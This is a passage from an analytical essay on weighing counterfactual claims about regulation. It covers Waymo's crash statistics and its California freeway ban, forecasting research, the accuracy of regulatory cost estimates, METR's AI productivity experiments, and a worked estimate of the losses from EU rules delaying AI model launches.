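The two estimates differ most in fleet size. Waymo had driven about 220 million miles by the end of March 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and 271 million by the end of June. That is about 50 million miles in a quarter, or 200 million a year, in the five cities it reports on. Americans drive about 3.3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's share is around 0.006 percent. That share would have to double more than five times to reach the 0.25 percent at which the blog essay starts its curve.

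With Waymo's fleet at this size, even a nationwide ban would lead to few extra deaths at first. Over the year to June 2026, its cars drove about 175 million miles in those cities. Human drivers would have had about four fatal crashes over that distance, compared with more than 36,000 road deaths nationwide. When its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week, Waymo calculated that they were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days.

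Factory output limits how quickly this can change. If a company built 100,000 cars in a year and each drove 60,000 miles a year, they would each year cover 6 billion miles, or 0.2 percent of the national total, and prevent at most about 130 fatal crashes. Covering 80 percent of American driving would take 44 million such cars, nearly as many as all the new cars and trucks Americans buy in three years.

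While cars are scarce, a rule in one city mostly moves them somewhere else. If Waymo sent the Minneapolis cars to Atlanta, where its figures show a larger gap between its cars and human drivers, they would prevent about 100 injury crashes over 17.8 million miles, twice as many as at Austin's rates. The country might gain even though Minneapolis would lose the benefit. A delay can also shrink over time. RAND assumed that people adopt the cars faster when they arrive later, so its 20-year delay at the start becomes a 10-year delay by the time the cars drive 80 percent of miles.

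The claim is strongest when many places restrict the cars at once. A company that expects most large cities to require monitors has less reason to build a factory, and not building one in 2027 would mean fewer cars in the 2030s. This loss would come years after the rule, as it does when drug companies drop a project because approval takes longer. It could be far larger than 49 crashes, but estimating it requires evidence about investment, which the crash statistics don't include.

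### Freeways, recalls and the risk of a backlash

California offers the best evidence for the other side. On November 11, 2026, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety" (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Six days earlier, three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). A widely shared video also showed one trying to pass police who were holding back traffic.

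Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all five areas where it had offered them, from Miami to Phoenix (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the second such pause of the year. By the end of November the company had also issued two safety recalls, one still without a fix (Carscoops, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

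The 82 percent figure covers only city streets, so none of this contradicts it. Waymo says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. The DMV restricted the cars on roads where nobody has published evidence that they are safer than human drivers. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction lasts until Waymo corrects the problems, and that the cars kept running on other streets. Some trips will be slower, and some passengers will take a human-driven car instead. The harm is probably small, and it ends when Waymo fixes its software.

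The construction closure also illustrates a risk that an average hides. A person who misreads a sign sends one car the wrong way, but driverless cars share their software, so the same mistake can happen in many cars at once, as it did three times on Route 101. Such an error could kill workers on foot in a freeway closure even if the fleet's overall record stayed excellent.

Waymo counts only crashes in which something touches its vehicle, so if a stopped taxi delays an ambulance, the patient's injury is left out of the comparison. *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (Trevellyan, 2026) mentions several months of reports of driverless taxis getting in the way of emergency crews. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that San Diego transport officials asked for more local control after the freeway bar and an incident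 at a trolley station. Nobody has estimated how often such delays hurt someone, so the net estimate leaves them out.

The argument for caution that RAND took most seriously concerns public opinion. Kalra warned that the reaction to one crash could "grind the industry to a halt", and thought the right standard was probably somewhere between slightly better than human drivers and nearly perfect. Groves said in an interview that Consumer Watchdog carried that the technology might go "on ice for 20 years" if the public wasn't ready for deaths.

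In the simple version of RAND's model, if a crash in 2025 had stopped driverless cars until 2045, they would save about 375,000 lives by 2070 instead of 1.05 million, a loss of 675,000. A one-year delay would mean 36,000 fewer lives saved. A year of extra caution would therefore save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of such a freeze by more than about 5.3 percentage points.

Experience since 2017 suggests that a complete freeze is less likely than Groves feared. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, and in 2023 a car from the General Motors company Cruise dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. According to Teoh and colleagues, those two crashes ended both companies' driverless programmes. Waymo continued, and its driverless mileage in San Francisco, where Cruise had run most of its cars, rose from 70,000 in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024.

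So a bad accident has so far stopped the company responsible and left room for a safer rival. That is less reassuring now that Waymo does so much of the driving. If Waymo caused a death and had to stop, a city could not judge whether another American operator's cars were safe enough to take over, because no other operator has published the mileage needed to tell.

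## How a forecaster should weigh such a claim

If Minneapolis requires monitors in driverless taxis and Waymo stays away, nobody will ever learn how many crashes its cars would have avoided there. By contrast, someone who gives the ordinance a 90 percent chance of passing can check that forecast after the vote with a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. The score is 0.01 if the ordinance passes and 0.81 if it fails. Lower is better, and the average over hundreds of forecasts shows who forecasts well. Claims about what would have happened can't be scored this way, so a person can make bad ones for a whole career without finding out.

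### Tests of counterfactual judgment

Political scientists have the same difficulty when they ask what would have happened if a leader had fallen or a war had not started. Tetlock and Belkin (2020, first published 1996) proposed criteria for telling plausible counterfactuals from implausible ones. By their criteria, a good counterfactual states exactly what changes and what follows. The steps in between must be consistent with each other, with the change itself, and with established theory and statistics. The counterfactual should also alter as little of the known history as possible and imply something else that people can check against evidence.

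One claim that does well by these criteria is that Apple would have offered its AI features on EU iPhones in October 2024 without the Digital Markets Act. It changes one law, and it implies that Apple would offer the features on devices the law didn't cover, as it did on Macs. The claim that Europe would have technology firms as large as America's without the GDPR does badly, because it requires changing much more than one law. Some scholars have called criteria of this kind unrealistic and too strict. For a forecaster, the bigger limitation is that they rule out bad claims but don't give the size of an effect.

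IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, tried to measure how well people judge the size of an effect. Its programme page, *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, noted that hardly anyone had studied how accurate counterfactual forecasts are. Since nobody can rerun history, IARPA had hundreds of people make predictions about computer simulations, which researchers can run again with one thing changed.

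Quartz's *How individuals and companies can get better at making decisions* describes the first round. One simulation used the strategy game Civilization V, with the computer playing all sides. Forecasters read a 57-page report on a game that the Incas came to dominate, then estimated how the Incas would have done if the river around their capital had dried up at the start. The researchers had replayed the game many times with and without the river, so they knew the average difference. Other simulations covered the spread of a species, a variant of chess, and a pandemic with or without school closures. Over a year, 30 "superforecasters", who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, answered 100 questions. They competed with students of intelligence analysis and teams from two research companies.

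The superforecasters' method is easy to copy. Before turning to the report, Ezra Karger, an economist on their team, counted how often each outcome occurred among the 300 players in 50 six-player practice games, and then asked what the river would change. The superforecasters also estimated separately before comparing reasons and revising. Tetlock, who worked on the project, has written that the results support the view that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, meaning that events they call 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

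It is less clear whether that skill carries over to real laws, because legislators don't get 50 practice runs. Karger later helped build a similar test for AI models, *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026), which gave language models reports on games of Freeciv, a free game in the style of Civilization, and asked about later turns. For some questions, the researchers copied a saved game, changed one thing, such as adding 500 gold to a treasury, and ran both versions so that each had an outcome to score. Across 30 models, the rank correlation between scores on the games and scores on real-world forecasts was 0.43, where 1 would mean an identical ranking and 0 no relation. That moderate correlation is for ordinary forecasts, and nobody can calculate it for counterfactual ones because real-world counterfactuals have no outcome to score.

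Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, tried a substitute that works on real history, asking how much a different past would change an expert's forecast. They used interviews and published work to estimate what four schools of thought on China believed, then revised those estimates with one past event changed. If the United States had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defenses, the school most worried about China would have lowered its estimate of the chance of a Chinese military attack within ten years only from 39 to 32 percent. None of the changes they tried turned a likely event into an unlikely one. They supplied the probabilities themselves and called the work a pilot, so it is evidence about the logic of experts' beliefs, not about China.

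The technique works well on claims about rules. Someone who blames a law for Europe's lag can ask how much higher their forecast of European growth would be if the EU repealed the law tomorrow. If the forecast hardly moves, they don't believe the law is the main cause. The exercise also corrects a bias that Scoblic and colleagues mention. People who imagine a different past tend to undo whatever was unusual, so a new law comes to mind first.

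### A conditional forecast is not an effect

Forecasting sites often ask questions like "If the law passes, will the model come late?" The answer is easy to mistake for the effect of the law. Lee and colleagues separate the two with standard notation. *P(Y | X)* is the probability of an outcome *Y* given that *X* happens. *P(Y | do(X))* is the probability of *Y* if somebody makes *X* happen while everything else stays the same. The effect of a rule is the difference between *P(Y | do(rule))* and *P(Y | do(no rule))*.

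An invented example shows how much these can differ. Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and a serious AI accident occurs in half of them. Accidents make legislators more likely to pass a law and make companies hold back new models out of caution. The law itself has no effect on launches.

| | Law passes | Law fails |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Model late in 16 of 40 futures | Model late in 4 of 10 futures |
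| No accident | Model late in 1 of 10 futures | Model late in 4 of 40 futures |
| Total | 17 of 50, or 34 percent | 8 of 50, or 16 percent |

Within each row, the risk of delay is the same with and without the law, at 40 percent after an accident and 10 percent otherwise. Yet a perfect forecaster would give a 34 percent chance of delay if the law passes and 16 percent if it fails. An opponent of the law could quote these correct forecasts to argue that it doubles the risk.

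The conditional forecast equals the effect only when nothing that makes the rule more likely also changes the outcome. This condition nearly holds when a court strikes down a law on a technicality, but it fails badly when a legislature reacts to a scandal, as Congress did after thalidomide. A forecaster can reduce the problem by identifying the likely common causes and making a separate forecast for each situation, as in the rows of the table. Scoring helps little because the law either passes or fails, so one forecast in each conditional pair can never be checked.

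### How accurate advance estimates have been

People have estimated the cost of rules in advance for decades, and a few researchers have checked those estimates. *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 2000) compared what government agencies expected rules on pollution and workplace safety to cost with what later studies found. The agencies' estimate of the total cost was too high for 14 of 28 rules and too low for 3. The other 11 estimates were about right or too unclear to judge.

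This is a good reason to discount predictions of heavy cost, but the cause of the errors matters. For American federal rules, agencies underestimated the cost of removing a unit of pollution about as often as they overestimated it. Their estimates of total cost were too high mainly because the rules removed less pollution than expected, so both the costs and the benefits were smaller than predicted.

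A hypothetical case in the working paper by Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999) shows that a cost estimate can be accurate by one measure and wrong by others. An agency expects 100 factories each to cut emissions from 100 units a day to 25, at $200,000 per factory, or $20 million in all. There turn out to be 200 factories, each of which emitted only 50 units a day and paid $100,000 to reach 25. The total cost is $20 million, as predicted, but the estimate for each factory was double the true figure, and the cost per unit of emissions removed, $4,000, is 50% higher than the agency expected.

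Some errors come from people adapting in ways the forecaster didn't imagine. Officials once expected that a limit on residues of the chemical hexachlorobenzene would force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. The farmers changed how they managed their herds, and three cows died. Other errors come from misjudging what would have happened without the rule. Industry had warned that cutting sulfur dioxide could cost $1,500 a ton, and permits to emit a ton later sold for about $150. But railroad deregulation and other changes would have removed about two million tons of the gas anyway. Harrington and colleagues point out that a later study has the same problem, because researchers can observe what happened with the rule but still have to guess what would have happened without it.

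These results don't show whether predictions of lost innovation tend to be too high or too low. The agencies estimated direct costs, such as equipment and running expenses. Harrington and colleagues list discouraged investment and slower innovation among the costs that agencies leave out.

The benefits of rules are no easier to predict than their costs. Cato Institute's *Presume Much* reports on later reviews by Resources for the Future, the research group that published the 1999 paper. Regulators had overestimated the benefits of 10 out of 22 rules or requirements by 25 percent or more, were about right on 6, and had underestimated 6. Cato is a critic of regulation, but the counts come from the research group. Baselines may again explain part of the overestimate, because some of the benefits that regulators predict may happen anyway, as Legal Planet's *Misestimating Regulatory Costs* (2022)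 notes. A forecaster should therefore be as wary of estimates of the harm a rule will prevent as of estimates of the cost it will impose.

Forecasts of AI progress, by contrast, have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months took six to 18 months. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most people expected. It had reached 94 percent by September.

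Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 20 points too low. Todd also writes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

These scores suggest different corrections for different links of the causal chain. A critic of a rule who says the delayed product will be very capable is probably right, and may even be too cautious. Inferring growth or jobs directly from that capability is much less justified.

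### How much a user gains

Software development has the best data on how much of a tool's capability turns into something people can use. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the GitHub study mentioned in connection with Italy, compares each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier. With all the tools in use, commits (saved changes to code) rose 180 percent, but releases rose only 30 percent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of apps in their first three months has not.

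This is because people still have to review, test and publish what AI writes. The study estimates the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. A value that far below 1 means that neither can easily replace the other, so new code piles up until someone reviews it.

The answer therefore depends on the measure. A coding assistant's estimated benefit is six times as large when measured by commits as when measured by releases, and zero when measured by total app use. Releases seem the best of the three for a claim about what the public lost, but they leave out the hours developers saved, the software companies write for themselves, and any change in quality.

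The leading experiments have not settled whether AI saves programmers time. In early 2025 METR randomly assigned programming tasks to be done with or without AI, and found that experienced developers took 19 percent longer with it. METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Developers who had taken part in the first experiment were 18 percent faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Newly recruited developers were 4 percent faster, with a margin from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower.

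In February 2026 METR announced that it did not trust these figures. Some developers had refused to take part, and 30 to 50 percent of participants said they had kept back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. Some tasks assigned to the group without AI were never finished. Pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Developers who ran several AI agents at once could not say how long each task had taken.

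Tasks that developers hold back can greatly distort the result. Suppose a developer has ten tasks of equal length, and AI cuts the time by 5 percent on seven of them and by 50 percent on the other three. If the developer submits only the seven, the experiment shows a saving of 5 percent, while the true figure is 18.5 percent. METR considers its raw results only very weak evidence of how much the benefit has grown. For now, a forecaster should give a wide range for the benefit per user and say which measure it is based on.

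### A procedure

The following steps put these findings, and the formula from the start, in the order in which a forecaster would use them.

1. Describe both worlds. Name the rule, the product, the place and the dates, and compare the rule with the most likely alternative, which is often a lighter rule.
2. Estimate each link of the causal chain separately, before looking at the total that the claimant gives.
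3. Start each estimate from a base rate, meaning how often the thing has happened in comparable past cases, and adjust for the details afterwards.
4. Ask what people will use instead from the first day, and how much of the benefit that gives them.
5. Estimate the harm the rule prevents with the same care, since regulators' predictions of benefit are often too high.
6. Discount interested sources. Take from them the facts only they know, such as when a team stopped work, and look elsewhere for the numbers. Give more weight to a statement that costs the speaker something.
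7. Carry a low, a middle and a high value through the formula, with a reason for each.
8. Write down what evidence would change the estimate, and by how much.

### A worked example

Suppose the EU proposes a new rule on general-purpose AI models, and an industry group says it will delay the next leading model and cost Europeans a billion dollars. The alternative to the new rule is the present law.

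Past delays provide the base rate for *P*, here the rise in the chance of a late launch because of the rule. In *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, 11 percent of releases came late or never to the EU and 7 percent to the UK, and no public release came late in the first five months of 2026. A run without delays does not make the risk zero. An old rule of thumb is to add one imaginary on-time release and one imaginary delay to the count. With about 20 releases and no delays, that gives 1 in 22, or about 5 percent, as the present chance of a delay from any cause.

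The new rule adds something to that. A reasonable middle value is 4 percentage points, the gap between the EU and the UK, because stricter enforcement of one law seems to have added roughly that much. The low value is 1 point, in case companies have become better at complying. The high value is 11 points, which would require the new rule alone to have as much effect as everything that held up releases over eight years.

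| Factor | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| *P*, added chance of a delay | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| *T*, length of the delay in months | 1 | 2.3 | 10 |
| *N*, Europeans who would use the model | 5 million | 10 million | 20 million |
| *b*, value to each user per month | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| 1 − *s*, share that other models can't replace | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Expected loss | $25,000 | $2.8 million | $220 million |

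The actual delays were about a month between the British and EU launches of Meta's agent Muse, 71 days for Claude 3 Opus, and 10 months for the first Claude app. The last three factors are assumptions, and a forecaster with sales figures or a survey could improve on them.

The rule most likely delays nothing, and the loss is zero. The expected loss averages that outcome with the less likely ones. If the rule causes a delay, the middle values imply a loss of $69 million, or about 15 cents per person in the EU.

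The ends of the table are too extreme to use as a range, since all five factors would hardly ever be low or high at once. If each factor has an 80 percent chance of lying between its low and high values, and the factors are independent, the expected loss has roughly an 80 percent chance of lying between $300,000 and $22 million. Weighting the low, middle and high values at 30, 40 and 30 percent gives an average of about $9 million, three times the middle estimate, because a few long and costly delays pull it up. A forecaster who needs a single number should use this average.

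You can reproduce the industry group's $1 billion by taking the middle values for users and benefit, treating a 10-month delay as certain, and ignoring every other model. A reader might not notice any one of these choices on its own. Together they give 1 × 10 × 10 million × $10 × 1 = $1 billion.

The estimate would be much closer to the group's if the rule held up every company's models, because Europeans could not switch to a rival's new one. With 100 million users, half of the benefit permanently lost and the other factors at their middle values, the expected loss would be $46 million, about 17 times the middle estimate. So the first thing to find out about a proposed rule is whether it would affect one company or all of them.

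A forecaster should subtract the harm the rule prevents from the total. If an AI accident would cost Europeans $1 billion, the rule breaks even against the $9 million by lowering the chance of that accident by 0.9 percentage points. Nobody can measure such a small change, but people can argue about whether it is plausible, which is more useful than arguing about whether safety matters. Companies' compliance costs are a separate item, and agencies' estimates of such costs have been too high more often than too low.

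A forecaster should spend the most time researching whether companies will wait and for how long, because *P* and *T* have the widest ranges in the table. The high value of *P* is 11 times the low one, and for *T* the ratio is 10, compared with 4 for the number of users and for the benefit. The strongest evidence would be a company's decision to hold back a product that it badly wants to sell in Europe. If such a decision raised *P* to 50 percent, the middle estimate would rise to about $35 million.

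### Questions that can be checked later

Nobody can score the counterfactual itself, but a claim about it usually implies other things that people can check. According to Edge (2015), Tetlock told a class on forecasting that tournament questions have to be "rigorously resolvable", which makes them narrow. The answers to the best of these questions would still change somebody's mind about the policy.

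| Question | Answer to expect if the claim is right |
|---|---|
| Will the next model to top the Epoch Capabilities Index reach EU consumers within 30 days of its US launch? | No, if EU rules seriously obstruct leading models |
| In the year from August 2026, will the share of releases that come late to the EU exceed the British share by more than 4 points? | Yes, if the AI Act adds to the delays from data protection law |
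| When a company blames a rule for a delay and the rule changes, does it launch within 90 days? | Yes, if the rule was the obstacle |
| In the month after a country lifts a block on an AI tool, does output there rise compared with similar countries? | Yes, if people relied on the tool and had no good substitute |
| Will Foresight's researchers apply to use the GP records under the government's wider permission by the end of 2027? | Yes, if the Covid restriction was holding them back |

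The question about output needs particular care because the two Italian papers on ChatGPT reached opposite conclusions from the same event after the researchers changed their measure and sample. Anyone planning such a comparison should name the measure, the countries and the dates before seeing the data.

Each side should also write down its probabilities before the outcome is known, so that an observer can calculate how much to update. Suppose a critic of EU rules gives a 40 percent chance that the next leading model will reach Europe more than 30 days late, a defender gives 5 percent, and an observer thinks each is equally likely to be right. If the model comes late, the observer should raise the probability that the critic is right to 0.40 ÷ (0.40 + 0.05), or 89 percent. If it arrives on time, the observer should lower it to 0.60 ÷ (0.60 + 0.95), or 39 percent. One on-time launch is therefore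 weak evidence against the critic, but five in a row, if they are independent, would lower the probability to 9 percent.

A late launch shows that a delay happened, and perhaps why, but not what Europeans lost by waiting. To judge that loss, a forecaster needs to know how many Europeans take up the model in its first month there, and how many of them drop another model to do so. If few people switch, most had already found a good enough substitute.
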